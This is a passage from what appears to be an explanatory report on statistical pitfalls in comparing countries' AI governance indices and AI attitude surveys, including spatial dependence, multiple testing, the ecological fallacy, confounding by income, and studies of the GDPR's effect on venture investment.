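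The usual remedies helped less than researchers might expect. Adding latitude to the regression left more than half of the results false, and comparing countries only within continents left 35% false. Adding the average among neighbours within 2,000 kilometres cut this to 6%, but the test then missed many real relationships of moderate strength. Models that let each country's result depend on its distance from every other country kept most of their ability to find real relationships, but 23% of their results were false when spatial dependence was strong. When the dependence came from shared ancestry, similar models based on language removed the false results.

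Claessens and colleagues reanalysed 12 published correlations, and six became compatible with no relationship. They tested only the simplest version of each correlation, so they do not say that the six original studies were wrong.

Other researchers doubt that every study needs the same correction. *Non-Independence of Nations* (2025) argues that controlling for dependence by default can remove a bias, improve precision, change nothing, reduce precision or introduce a new bias, depending on how the countries came to be alike. For example, if neighbours adopted similar AI laws because a cross-border scandal alarmed them all, a control for location could remove the effect under study. Claessens and colleagues defend their simulations in *Controls for non-independence should reflect the data-generating process*, pointing out that the common controls perform badly whether or not a better class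 of models exists. For AI indices, the two positions are compatible on the main point, which is that an analyst has to say why the countries resemble each other before choosing a correction. Analysts who report only a correlation across 40 countries skip that step.

### Nine hundred pairs

The examples so far each involve one correlation, but AGILE has 43 indicators, which form 43 × 42 / 2 = 903 pairs. Even if no indicators were truly related, about 45 pairs would be significant at the 5% level, and about one would have a correlation stronger than 0.5. Anyone looking for a striking result could find one and write a plausible explanation afterwards.

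If an analyst tests one outcome, such as AI investment, against 43 unrelated indicators, the chance of finding at least one correlation that is significant at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95⁴³, or about 89%, assuming the tests are independent.

The Bonferroni correction, the simplest, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 903 tests and 40 countries, r then has to reach about 0.59 to be significant. This guards well against false findings but would miss most true correlations of 0.4 or 0.5, and no other correction would make 40 countries enough for so many tests.

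A correlation can also mislead after surviving a correction for multiple tests, as one of Hung's results shows. The 12 variables make 66 pairs, of which about three would be significant by chance. The share of fish and other aquatic animals in a country's meat supply correlates at 0.66 with the intensity of its AI research, which with 24 countries is strong enough to survive Bonferroni's correction for 66 tests. Eating fish is not a plausible cause of AI research. The likelier explanation is Galton's problem, because the sample includes several Asian countries that probably combine a fish-rich diet with a strong research focus on AI.

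*The Sentience Readiness Index* reports 15 correlations between its six categories, and all are significant, when chance would produce about one. Shared EU membership could explain part of this pattern. The scoring method could too, because language models scored every category before people reviewed the results. A model's general bias in favor of a country may raise that country's scores in all six.

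### What happened to growth regressions

Economists ran into these problems when they tried to explain why some countries grow faster than others. They used regression, which estimates how an outcome changes with one factor while holding others constant. They could not determine from theory which factors to include, and by the 1990s they had dozens of candidates, while their sample could never exceed the number of countries. A factor could be significant alongside two others but not when a third was added.

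Levine and Renelt (1992), in *A Sensitivity Analysis of Cross-Country Growth Regressions*, tested how far the published findings depended on such choices. Their method, extreme bounds analysis, keeps a few standard factors and the factor of interest in every regression and tries every combination of up to three others. Each regression gives a range of two standard errors on either side of its estimate. If the lowest point across all the ranges is below zero and the highest is above it, the factor counts as fragile. Almost all the results were fragile. The main exceptions were that countries with a higher share of investment in GDP grew faster, and that the investment share rose with the ratio of trade to GDP.

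Sala-i-Martin (1997), in *I Just Ran Four Million Regressions*, thought the extreme bounds test too harsh, because a factor fails if even one regression out of thousands is unfavourable. He tested 59 factors in 30,856 regressions each, first without and then with the investment rate. Fifty-eight of the 59 failed the test. So did a country's initial income, although it was significant in all but seven of 32,509 regressions.

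The only factor that passed was the Confucian share of the population. This share is zero in most countries and above zero mainly in the East Asian economies that grew fastest, so Sala-i-Martin interprets it as little more than a label for that region. The strictest test in the literature therefore failed to exclude a case of Galton's problem.

Sala-i-Martin proposed looking at the whole distribution of estimates instead. A factor passes if at least 95% of the distribution lies on one side of zero, with better-fitting regressions given more weight. By this standard 21 of the 59 passed, including the rule of law and years of openness to trade. The results depend heavily on this weighting. The number of revolutions and coups passed although it was significant in under 3% of its regressions, because a few well-fitting ones carried nearly all the weight. If every regression counts equally, six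 of the 21 fall below 95% in his table, though his text mentions only four.

Sturm and de Haan (2005), in *Determinants of Long-term Growth*, found that robust estimation, which limits the influence of outliers, changed which factors were significant.

AI governance data are less suited to regression than growth data were. AGILE has more indicators than countries, so no ordinary regression could include them all, and every published result will depend on which ones the analyst left out. It would help to publish the result under every reasonable choice of factors, as Sala-i-Martin did, or to fix the choices in advance, as Claessens and colleagues did when they registered their list of 12 correlations before running any of the new models.

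### When the sample is every country

The Oxford index covers 195 countries, which is nearly all of them. One could object that significance tests are therefore irrelevant, because they account for sampling error.

The objection is right when the aim is only to describe the data. If the 2025 scores correlate at 0.2 with some other measure across all 195 countries, then 0.2 is the correlation in those data, and no interval is needed. The objection does not apply to the smaller indices. The 40 countries in AGILE are neither the whole world nor a random sample of it, because the compilers chose them to cover different regions, income levels and stages of technological development. An interval calculated from them is, if anything, too narrow as a guide to the other 155.

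Most people who cite a correlation want to claim that it will hold next year, or that a country that raises its score can expect a change in something else. But countries' scores would have come out somewhat differently after another election or a delayed bill, and the pattern may depend on such accidents. A permutation test can examine this without treating the countries as a sample. It keeps the income figures where they are, assigns the governance scores to countries at random, calculates r, and repeats this thousands of times. With 40 countries, about 5% of the random assignments will give a correlation stronger than 0.31 in either direction, so a published correlation of 0.25 is no stronger than what shuffling often produces. The test assumes that any country could have received any score, so countries that share a law have to be shuffled together as a block.

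Scores also contain random error even when no country is missing. *The Sentience Readiness Index* scored 15 of its 31 jurisdictions at least three times, and the results for one jurisdiction typically varied by about four points. The Netherlands ranged from 30.4 to 50.3, which would place it anywhere from 19th to first.

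## Reasoning from national averages to people

The correlations discussed so far compare countries, but much of AI policy is about people. A ministry planning an AI literacy campaign, for example, may use a chart of national averages to judge which of its citizens distrust AI. Inferring how individuals behave from a relationship between group averages is the ecological fallacy. "Ecological" here refers to data on areas and their populations. Inferring a company's conduct from its country's score is the same mistake.

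### Robinson's census figures

*Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (Robinson, 1950) used the 1930 US census to show how large the error can be. Among the 97 million people aged ten and over, 16% of Black residents were illiterate, compared with 3% of white residents. Across individuals, the correlation between being Black and being illiterate was 0.203. The correlation between an area's percentage of Black residents and its percentage of illiterate residents was 0.773 across the 48 states and 0.946 across the Census Bureau's nine regional divisions.

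For birthplace, even the sign of the correlation with illiteracy changed. About 10% of immigrants were illiterate, compared with 3% of people born in the United States, which gives a correlation of +0.118 across individuals. The correlation was −0.526 across states and −0.619 across divisions, because immigrants had mostly settled in the North and West, where illiteracy was lower than in the South.

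The number of illiterate immigrants in a state cannot be calculated from the percentage of its residents who are immigrants and the percentage who are illiterate. Many different numbers fit the same two percentages, and each gives a different correlation between immigration status and illiteracy among individuals. Robinson concluded that the correlation across areas and the correlation across individuals are "almost certainly not equal".

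His correlations also grew as the areas got larger, because averaging over bigger groups removes more of the variation between people. Surveys of attitudes to AI are often reported as averages over large areas. Stanford HAI, for example, contrasts optimistic Southeast Asia with sceptical North America and Europe. Such contrasts usually look clearer than the same answers sorted by country, and much clearer than individual answers.

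### Nine people in three countries

A small invented example shows how the relationship can reverse.

| Country | Incomes ($ thousand) | Trust in AI (0 to 100) | Average income | Average trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 10, 15 | 60, 70, 80 | 10 | 70 |
| B | 20, 25, 30 | 45, 55, 65 | 25 | 55 |
| C | 40, 50, 60 | 30, 40, 50 | 50 | 40 |

Inside every country, trust rises with income in a straight line, so r = 1. The three national averages correlate at −0.99. Pooling all nine people gives −0.60, which is a mixture of the two patterns. A formula from Robinson's paper, rearranged, shows how they combine:

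$$r = \eta_x\eta_y\,r_B + \sqrt{1-\eta_x^2}\,\sqrt{1-\eta_y^2}\;r_W$$

Here r_B is the correlation between the national averages, and r_W is the correlation within countries, calculated from each person's distance from their own country's averages. The term η² is the share of a measure's total variation that lies between countries, which is 0.89 for income and 0.69 for trust. The between-country part is 0.785 × (−0.99) = −0.78 and the within-country part is 0.183 × 0.94 = +0.17, which add up to about −0.60. The within-country correlation is 0.94 instead of 1 because trust rises by two points per thousand dollars in A and B, but by only one in C.

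Analysts who have data on individuals can estimate both relationships at once:

trust = a + b_W × (person's income − country's average income) + b_B × country's average income

In the example, b_W is 1.33 and b_B is −0.73. Within a country, a person who earns a thousand dollars more has 1.33 more points of trust on average, while a country whose average income is a thousand dollars higher has average trust 0.73 points lower. Regressing trust on income without this split gives −0.51, which describes neither relationship. A multilevel model makes the same split and also accounts for the similarity of people who live in the same country.

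Interviewing more people in each country makes the within-country estimate more precise but does little for the between-country estimate, because a survey of 48,000 people in 47 countries still has only 47 national averages.

### Trust in AI between countries

Zeng and colleagues find that trust in AI falls as GDP per person rises, using a 2024 Ipsos survey of 23,685 online adults in 32 countries. They report the same pattern for optimism and awareness. Readers could easily misread their sentence "Higher income levels correlate with declining awareness" as a claim about richer people, but the incomes are national averages.

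Newer surveys find a similar but less clear pattern. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), which again covers 32 countries, reports that people in Asia and Latin America are on average more likely to see more benefits than drawbacks in AI, while those in Europe and North America are more likely to feel nervous. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a study for the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, surveyed 48,340 people online in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025, with about a thousand per country. The share willing to trust AI was 57% in emerging economies and 39% in advanced ones, and ranged from 25% in Finland to 79% in Nigeria.

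Some "emerging" economies are wealthy, however. Gillespie and colleagues use the International Monetary Fund's classification, which includes Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Both are wealthy, and both are among the six countries with the highest trust. Norway, one of the richest countries in the world, is also above 50%.

The pattern is weaker still in the 25-country survey behind Pew Research Center's *Concern and excitement about AI* (October 2025). Across the countries, a median of 34% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, 42% were equally concerned and excited, and 16% were more excited. Roughly half were more concerned than excited in the United States, Italy, Australia, Greece and Brazil, although Brazil is much poorer than the other four. Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025) reports the lowest figures as 16% in South Korea and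 19% in India, which have very different incomes.

Pew's results on awareness contradict those of Zeng and colleagues. Pew found that people in wealthier countries tend to have heard or read more about AI, and IT-Online reports that the share who have heard a lot ranges from 12% in Kenya to 53% in Japan. Ipsos asked a different question, about awareness of AI in products and services. It also interviewed only people who are online, while Pew's samples include people who seldom use the internet.

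### Trust in AI between people

Gillespie and colleagues also break down their results by household income. The table uses percentages from the same survey to compare groups of countries with groups of people.

| | Emerging economies | Advanced economies | High earners | Low earners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willing to trust AI | 57 | 39 | 69 | 32 |
| Use AI at least every few months | 80 | 58 | 88 | 47 |
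| Have had training in AI | 50 | 32 | 70 | 18 |
| Know at least a moderate amount about AI | 64 | 46 | 80 | 33 |
| Feel able to use AI effectively | 74 | 51 | 80 | 44 |

On every row, emerging economies score higher than advanced ones, but high earners score higher than low earners. Graduates are also more willing to trust AI than other people are (52% compared with 39%).

These breakdowns by income have two weaknesses. Income is self-reported, with respondents placing their own household on a scale from 1 (lowest income group) to 10 (highest). The scale also comes closer to measuring a person's standing within a country than their income in dollars, so a "high earner" in Nigeria may have less money than a "low earner" in Switzerland.

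The breakdowns also pool all 47 countries, so some of the gap between high and low earners could come from where they live. If countries differed only by whether their economies were emerging or advanced, location could explain at most 57 − 39 = 18 of the 37 points between high and low earners, and only if all the high earners lived in emerging economies and all the low earners in advanced ones. Differences between individual countries could add to this, but high and low earners would have to be extremely unevenly spread across countries for location to explain the whole gap. A separate table for each country would show how much of the gap location explains.

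Comparisons within countries support the same conclusion, although they cover other characteristics and attitudes. Pew Research Center (2025) found that in South Korea, 39% of people who have heard a lot about AI are mainly excited about it, compared with 19% of those who have heard a little. In many of the countries Pew surveyed, people who are more aware of AI are also more excited about it. Pew also found that older people, less educated people and light internet users are more concerned about AI. Ipsos reports that 70% of workers with high incomes say AI has saved them time at work, compared with 54% of those with low incomes, though these figures are averages across countries.

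Pew found that women are more concerned about AI than men, whereas Gillespie and colleagues found no gender difference on any of their main measures. The results may differ because trust and concern are different attitudes.

Trust and AI use are positively correlated across both individuals and countries, but the correlation is stronger across countries. Gillespie and colleagues report a correlation of 0.48 between individuals, while the country averages they publish correlate at 0.87. Robinson found the same pattern for race and illiteracy.

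Robinson's formula gives a rough estimate of the correlation within countries. If people's trust scores have a standard deviation of about 1.4 on the seven-point scale, only about a tenth of the variation in either measure lies between countries. The correlation of 0.87 between national averages then contributes about 0.09 to the pooled 0.48, and the correlation within countries is roughly 0.44. So people who use AI more than their compatriots also tend to trust it more, but this correlation is about half as strong as the one between national averages.

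### What different policy claims need

A national average is enough to support a claim about a whole population. A government that wants to know whether most citizens support regulating AI can rely on a well-sampled national percentage. A company deciding where to launch an AI product first can also compare national averages, because it is choosing between countries.

A claim about which people hold a view needs data on individuals in the country concerned. Trust in AI is higher in poorer countries, but this does not show that poorer people within a country feel well protected. In the survey by Gillespie and colleagues, 69% of high earners consider existing laws on AI sufficient, compared with 28% of low earners. Regulation is supported by 54% of high earners and by 72 to 75% of people with middle or low incomes. A government that relied on the national pattern would expect low earners to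 want the least protection, although they are the least likely to consider current laws sufficient.

Claims about change need another kind of evidence. "Trust will fall as our country gets richer" is about one country over time, and "training will raise trust" is about how a person changes after a course. Sixty per cent of people with AI training trust AI, compared with 37% of those without, but people who already like AI may be more likely to sign up. An experiment that assigned training at random would be much better evidence.

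### Who answers online surveys

Even a claim about averages fails if the sample does not resemble the population. Gillespie and colleagues recruited respondents through commercial online panels, whose members have signed up to answer surveys. They matched each national sample to official figures on age, gender and region, with some exceptions, but not on education. The share of graduates was about right in most advanced economies but too high in the samples from emerging economies. In India, 87% of respondents had a university degree. The samples from China, Egypt and Nigeria were also more urban than the population.

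The error depends on how many extra graduates the sample contains and how much their views differ from everyone else's. If 15% of Indian adults have a degree and graduates' trust is 13 points higher, as in the pooled data, the extra graduates raise India's figure by (0.87 − 0.15) × 13, or about 9 points. Correcting for this would lower India's trust from 76% to about 67%, still far above the 39% average for advanced economies. The extra graduates could explain India's entire 37-point lead only if graduates were about 51 points more trusting than other Indians.

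Gillespie and colleagues ran a similar check and found that the differences between countries remained after they controlled for age and education. This is reassuring, but only about those two characteristics. In a country where many people are offline, those who join an online panel probably also differ from their neighbours in their enthusiasm for technology, and adjusting for education does not remove that difference.

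### How people use answer scales

Respondents who hold the same opinion can give different answers. Some tend to agree with almost any statement, which psychologists call acquiescence. Others prefer the ends or the middle of a scale. If such habits differ between countries, the averages will differ too, even if opinions are the same.

Suppose a third of people in each of two countries would answer 3 on a seven-point trust scale, a third 4 and a third 5. If answers of 5 or more count as trusting, the trust figure is 33% in both countries. If a habit of agreeing then raises every answer in one country by one point, its figure becomes 67%.

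The cut-off can also change how countries rank. Hungary ranks above Costa Rica by the share of people willing to trust AI, but its average answer is lower, at 4.1 against 4.4. Hungarians who distrust AI may reject it more strongly than Costa Ricans who distrust it, or those who trust it may choose milder answers. The share and the average are not enough to tell which is the case.

Acquiescence, the habit of agreeing with statements, probably does not explain the whole gap between emerging and advanced economies, because it should raise agreement with negative statements as well as positive ones. In emerging economies, between 74% and 82% of people felt optimistic or excited about AI, but only 56% felt worried, compared with at least 61% in advanced economies. Pew's question is less prone to acquiescence because it asks people to choose between being more concerned, more excited or equally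 both.

Answering habits can also inflate correlations between individuals. In Gillespie and colleagues' statistical model, confidence in institutions and safeguards is the strongest predictor of trust in AI, with a coefficient of 0.62, compared with 0.23 for expected benefits, 0.11 for AI literacy and −0.08 for perceived risks. The model accounts for 79% of the variation in trust, which is unusually high for attitudes, perhaps partly because people who tend to agree with survey statements will say both that they trust AI and that they have confidence in the organisations behind it.

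Gillespie and colleagues had each questionnaire translated and then translated back into English to check the wording, but this does not show how people use the scale. One remedy is to ask all respondents to rate the same fictional AI system, then compare each respondent's other answers with that rating.

### What averages can establish

National averages do put limits on what individuals can be like. If 80% of people use AI and 70% trust it, then 20% don't use it and 30% don't trust it. Even if these are entirely different people, they make up only 50% of the population, so at least 50% must both use and trust AI. The overlap cannot be larger than the smaller group, so it is at most 70%. In general, for two groups that make up a% and b% of a population,

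$$\max(0,\;a+b-100)\;\le\;\text{share in both}\;\le\;\min(a,b)$$

This method of bounds needs no assumption about how the two characteristics are related. In Nigeria, 92% of respondents use AI and 79% trust it, so between 71% and 79% do both. For emerging economies as a group (80% and 57%), the range is 37% to 57%. For advanced economies (58% and 39%), it is 0% to 39%, so the averages alone are compatible with no user trusting AI.

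Ipsos says that people are now about equally likely to call themselves excited and nervous about AI, and that these are often the same people. If 50% of people reported each feeling, anywhere from 0% to 50% could report both. The averages alone cannot show that the same people often have both feelings, but Ipsos can check this because it has each person's answers.

Bounds on the overlap between two groups are tightest when the percentages are close to 0 or 100, and when an analyst calculates them for each country before combining them. Suppose two countries have equal populations. In one, 90% of people use AI and 90% trust it, and in the other both figures are 30%. The pooled figures are both 60%, so at least 20% of people must both use and trust AI. Calculated separately, the minimum is 80% in the first country and 0% in the second, which averages to 40%.

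Researchers can show how much an online survey leaves unknown about a country's adults. If 60% of adults are online and 76% of those trust AI, trusting internet users make up about 46% of all adults. Anywhere from none to all of the offline 40% could trust AI, so national trust lies between about 46% and 86%. Narrowing this range requires an assumption about people the survey did not cover.

Bounds can also be too wide to be useful. In Robinson's New England data, 1.1% of residents were Black and 3.6% were illiterate, so the averages are consistent with any illiteracy rate among Black residents from 0% to 100%. The true rate was about 5%.

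### From people back to countries

The reverse error is to use differences between individuals to infer differences between countries. In the nine-person example, someone with data only from country A would see trust rise with income and expect the richer country C to be the most trusting, but it is the least trusting.

Individuals who use AI more also trust it more, but a government can't assume from this that wider use will raise national trust. In the 17 countries that Gillespie and colleagues surveyed in both 2022 and 2024, the share of employees who use AI at work rose from 54% to 67%, while people's average willingness to rely on AI fell from 4.3 to 4.0 on the seven-point scale. Other things changed in those years, including the arrival of ChatGPT, so this does not prove that wider use lowers trust.

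In Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*, Nicole Gillespie suggests that trust is higher in emerging economies because AI offers people there greater relative benefits. People in these countries report more benefits (82% against 65%), and individuals who expect benefits are more trusting. But if benefits explain the gap in trust between countries, the gap should shrink among people who report similar benefits. The study's model partly supports this explanation. After accounting for trust, expected benefits, literacy, perceived risks and confidence in institutions, living in an emerging economy has almost no direct link with accepting AI. But the model includes all these attitudes at once, so it can't isolate the role of benefits.

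Researchers at Harvard's school of public health later reanalysed Robinson's data. According to Harvard Medical School, they accept his calculations but think other scientists drew too strong a lesson from them and relied too heavily on individual data. Robinson's tables show that such data can miss differences between places. In the four northern and western divisions that he prints, about 4% of Black residents were illiterate, compared with 19% in the other five, which include the whole South. White illiteracy was just under 3% in both sets of divisions. Race made a large difference where states ran segregated, poorly funded schools for Black children, and a much smaller one elsewhere.

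A survey confined to a single southern state would have shown the gap between Black and white residents, but not how much of it came from the state's schools, because everyone interviewed lived under the same school system. Likewise, a survey inside one country can show which citizens trust AI more, but not whether a national AI law raised or lowered their trust.

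## Confounding and reverse causation: wealth, AI industry and regulation

A comparison between countries can show whether a law caused a change only if researchers rule out other explanations for the same pattern. This applies equally to the claim that strict AI rules slow innovation and the claim that good rules help it.

Leroe-Munoz states the first view plainly in *International Research Shows Strict Rules Hinder AI Innovation*. He leads technology policy at the Bay Area Council, a Californian business association. His evidence is a study of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in May 2018. *Privacy protection laws, national culture, and artificial intelligence innovation around the world* (Yoon, Belkhouja and Dau, 2025) compared AI patents in 48 countries from 2000 to 2019 and estimated that the GDPR reduced AI patents in EU countries by 10.8%.

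On the other side, *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) calls thoughtful regulation the "foundation" of innovation, but supports this with analogies to aviation and pharmaceuticals. A student group at Harvard tried to test the relationship between regulation and innovation with country data.

### A regression inside one index

Mills, Mehrotra and Noorbakhsh (2025), in *Regulating Innovation*, took all their data from the Oxford index. Their outcome was its technology pillar, which scores the maturity, innovation capacity and skills of a country's technology sector. They looked for explanations among the indicators of the government pillar and kept those that were significant at the 5% level:

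technology = 18.2 + 0.126 × cybersecurity + 0.270 × regulatory quality + 0.087 × ethical principles − 0.259 × responsiveness to change

Every item is scored from 0 to 100, so a regulatory quality score 10 points higher goes with a technology score 2.7 points higher when the other three items are equal. They also report an R² of 0.58 between regulatory quality and the technology score. From this they conclude that solid regulatory frameworks "can really help drive innovation", while regulating too quickly can slow it.

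The first conclusion depends on what "regulatory quality" means. The indicator measures perceptions of whether a government makes sound rules that promote private business. A country can score well with strict rules or with very few. The finding is therefore close to the claim that countries with a good business climate have strong technology sectors.

The second conclusion has a similar problem, because a government that repeals rules quickly is also responsive to change. The negative coefficient could also come from overlap between the indicators. Suppose responsiveness correlates with technology at 0.5 and with regulatory quality at 0.8, and regulatory quality correlates with technology at 0.7. In a regression of technology on both indicators, the standardized coefficient for responsiveness is (0.5 − 0.7 × 0.8) / (1 − 0.8²) = −0.17. The coefficient is negative even though more responsive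 countries in this example tend to have stronger technology sectors.

Mills and colleagues' method of filling gaps in the data adds another link between technology and regulation scores. They sorted countries by total index score, a third of which came from the technology pillar, and estimated each country's missing values from the countries near it in the list. A strong technology sector therefore moves a country up the list and raises the estimate for its missing regulation score.

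Mills and colleagues write that they cannot infer causality, and ask whether the policies might just reflect an already thriving technology scene. That caution is right, but it contradicts their heading "Responsive Governments Hinder Innovation". Their regression also leaves out national income, the most obvious alternative explanation.

### Income as a confounder

A confounder is a third factor that affects both of the things an analyst compares. Rich countries can pay for regulators and courts as well as universities and data centres, so governance scores and AI output would rise together even if neither affected the other.

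The partial correlation shows how much of a relationship remains after an analyst holds a third measure constant. With x as the governance score, y as the outcome and z as income,

$$r_{xy\cdot z}=\frac{r_{xy}-r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}}$$

If the score and the outcome correlate at 0.5, and each correlates with income at 0.7, the partial correlation controlling for income is (0.5 − 0.7 × 0.7) / (1 − 0.7²) = 0.01/0.51, or about 0.02. Among countries with similar incomes, the score is then almost uncorrelated with the outcome.

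A control for income works less well if income is only a rough stand-in for the real confounder. Suppose capable public administration drives both measures and GDP per person tracks it imperfectly. Each measure might then correlate with GDP per person at 0.6 instead of 0.7. The same formula gives a partial correlation of (0.5 − 0.36) / (1 − 0.36) = 0.22, which would be statistically significant across 135 countries. An analyst could report that the relationship "survives controlling for income" even though policy has no effect.

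### How closely the indices follow income

Levy Yeyati regressed countries' scores in seven indices on the logarithm of GDP per person and on whether a country is in Latin America or the Caribbean. The first column of figures gives his results in points per doubling of income. The second is the square root of his R², which puts the regressions on the same scale as a correlation. The last gives his separate, simple correlations with GDP.

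| Index | Extra points per doubling of income | Correlation with income and region together | Correlation of the innovation score alone with GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GIRAI, first edition | 5.6 | 0.60 | – |
| Oxford | 4.9 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| IMF | 4.7 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| OECD Going Digital | 2.7 | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| Tortoise | 2.6 | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| AGILE | 2.2 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| Stanford | 1.0 | 0.16 | 0.01 |

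Income is significant for every index except Stanford's. Yet Levy Yeyati also writes that the correlation between GDP per person and the indices is "mostly rather weak", and concludes that a country does not necessarily need a high income to be ready for AI. Those correlations come from a different calculation, which uses only the innovation and research part of each index, and apparently GDP itself instead of its logarithm.

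Leaving out the logarithm weakens a correlation. If six countries have incomes of 2.5, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 thousand dollars and every doubling adds five points to a country's score, the score correlates at 1 with the logarithm of income but at 0.91 with income itself. The choice of countries also affects the correlation. The weakest plain correlations are for Stanford and the OECD, whose lists are short and include mostly richer countries. Once the two sets of results are on the same scale, they differ less than his wording suggests.

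His significance tests need more caution because he does not report the number of observations in his regressions. If the regressions include the repeated entries in his data, so that every country is counted twice, the standard errors are too small by a factor of about 1.4, and the p-value for income in AGILE should be about 0.05 instead of 0.006. The results for Oxford and the IMF would probably remain significant after the correction.

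Latin American and Caribbean countries score 12.7 points lower on GIRAI and 9.0 points lower on the Oxford index than other countries with the same income. An analyst would therefore have to account for background factors besides income.

### When the index contains the outcome

AI development is one of AGILE's four pillars, so any correlation between the total score and a country's GDP or the size of its AI industry is partly built into the score.

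The built-in correlation between the total and each pillar is 1/√4, or 0.5, if the four pillars are uncorrelated and have equal weights and spreads. A study could therefore find a correlation of 0.5 between "AI governance" and AI development even if laws and institutions had no connection with the AI industry. If the two wide pillars have standard deviations of 20 and the two narrow ones 8, as in the earlier illustration of AGILE's weights, the total's correlation with each wide pillar rises to 0.66.

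The same reasoning applies to income. Levy Yeyati finds that AGILE's development pillar correlates with GDP at 0.70. If the pillars had the same invented spreads and income had no link to the other three, the total would still correlate with GDP at 0.70 × 0.66 = 0.46. His regression gives 0.57 for income and region together, so the development pillar alone could produce most of that figure.

The remedy is to drop the overlapping pillar and recalculate the AGILE scores, which roughly halves rich countries' lead. Some overlap would remain because the effectiveness pillar also counts contributions to open-source AI software.

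The Oxford index has the same problem. Its Development and Diffusion pillar has a weight of 25%, and would correlate with the total at 0.57 even if the pillars were unrelated and had equal spread. A claim that "readiness" predicts a strong AI sector needs to be tested against an outcome that is not in the index.

### Industry first, rules second

Reverse causation occurs when the supposed effect produces the supposed cause. Governments have more reason to regulate AI where companies build and sell it, and more experts to help them write the rules. An analyst who finds more AI laws in countries with more AI investment could conclude that clear rules attract investors, even if the investment came first and prompted the laws.

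A weak industry can also lead to looser rules. Yoon and colleagues cite Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness, which raised concerns that the GDPR could hinder the EU's digital ambitions. If governments respond to such concerns by relaxing their rules, countries with weak AI sectors will tend to have lenient laws. Both mechanisms make strictness and innovation rise and fall together, which could hide real damage from strict rules.

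Measures of enforcement can also be confounded by where companies are based. In *The effect of the GDPR on AI innovation*, a master's thesis in economics, Desmet (2025) identifies the strictest EU countries by the total GDPR fines they have imposed. The list includes Ireland and Luxembourg, which host the European headquarters of large American technology companies. Their regulators handle the biggest cases because the industry is there, so high fines are weak evidence of how strictly they treat a typical company.

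### Harm and public alarm

Alarm about a technology can produce the opposite pattern. If a scandal makes investors cautious and also pushes parliament to act, investment falls and rules tighten at about the same time, even if the rules have no effect on investors.

Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025) note in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* that data breaches and related scandals led to calls for tighter privacy rules. The best-known scandal, over the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica's use of Facebook data, broke in March 2018, two months before the GDPR took effect. A fall in investment that summer could reflect either event. Checking when investment first fell can help to separate them, but investors may react to a law before it applies.

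### Controlling for a consequence of the law

It may seem safest to control for everything available. That is a mistake when the law itself changes one of the controls.

Suppose a privacy law lowers a country's research spending by 10 units, and each unit of spending produces half a patent. The law therefore reduces patents by five. A regression that holds research spending constant finds no effect, because it compares countries with the same spending and the law reduces patents only by lowering spending.

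It can even find a benefit. Suppose each country's patents equal half its research spending plus half its stock of talent, which the analyst cannot measure. Research spending equals talent in countries without the law, and talent minus 10 in countries with it. Take two countries that both spend 50:

| | Research spending | Talent | Patents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the law | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| With the law | 50 | 60 | 55 |

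The law appears to add five patents when it actually removes five, because controlling for spending means comparing a talented country under the law with a less talented one outside it.

An analyst therefore needs to know when each control variable was measured. Income measured before a law exists can't be a result of that law, but research spending measured three years later can be.

### Before and after, with a control group

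A difference-in-differences design compares the change in a group that gets a new law with the change in a group that does not. Suppose EU start-ups close 200 venture capital deals a month before a law and 180 after it, while American start-ups go from 400 to 440. If EU deals had grown by 10% like American ones, they would have reached 220. The estimated effect is 180/220 − 1, or about −18%, although EU deals fell by only 10%.

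This comparison removes stable differences, such as the larger American market, and shocks that hit both sides equally, such as a global recession. It assumes parallel trends, meaning that the two groups would have changed in the same proportion without the law. Researchers can check whether the groups moved together before the law, but they can't observe whether that would have continued without it.

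Johnson (2024) reviews the literature on the GDPR in *Economic Research on Privacy Regulation*. He warns that a suitable control group is hard to find, and that companies' compliance and regulators' enforcement both vary. He finds that economists have largely, though not universally, documented harm to firms. He also reports some objective improvements in privacy, which studies of patents or investment do not measure.

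### Venture capital after the GDPR

The most widely cited figure comes from *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, by Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman, who used two databases of investment deals from January 2014 to April 2019. According to the publisher's summary, INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), the number of monthly deals in EU ventures fell by 26.1% relative to deals in American ventures. A comparison with the rest of the world gave similar results.

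A causal reading is more plausible because the fall was about 31% for ventures that rely more on data, and 34% relative to the United States for early-stage deals. A general European slowdown would also have hit ventures that handle little personal data. Comparing the two kinds of venture supports a causal reading only to the extent that they would otherwise have done equally well.

A relative fall also depends on what the control group did. *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025), from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, charts monthly deals by American investors. Their deals with American ventures rose from about 200 in 2014 to about 350 after the GDPR, while those with EU ventures fell from about 80 to 50. In proportional terms, slightly more than half of the widening gap comes from the growth in deals with American ventures. Attributing that part of the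 gap to the GDPR is valid only if deals with EU ventures would have grown similarly without it.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, has published two figures for the GDPR's effect on investment. ITIF's *Venture Capital Invested in EU Technology Firms Has Fallen* (2018) put the fall in money invested at more than 50%. It cited the first working paper, which covered only the months since May 2018 and found 18% fewer deals. ITIF's *GDPR Reduced EU VC Investment in Technology 26 Percent* (2025) described the 26% as a fall in investment since the law was enacted. The study's 26.1% is a fall in the number of deals, not in money invested, and its data end in April 2019.

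The number of AI investment deals and the amount invested can move very differently because a few huge deals make up most of the total. According to *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026), mega-deals account for about 73% of the value of global AI investment.

In a follow-up study that separates investors by location, Jia and colleagues report that EU deals with an American lead investor fell by 20.6% in number and 13.2% in value relative to American deals. For EU investors the falls were 13.0% and 4.5%, and neither was statistically significant. This does not prove that EU investors did not react, since the estimated fall in the number of their deals is almost two-thirds of the fall for American investors.

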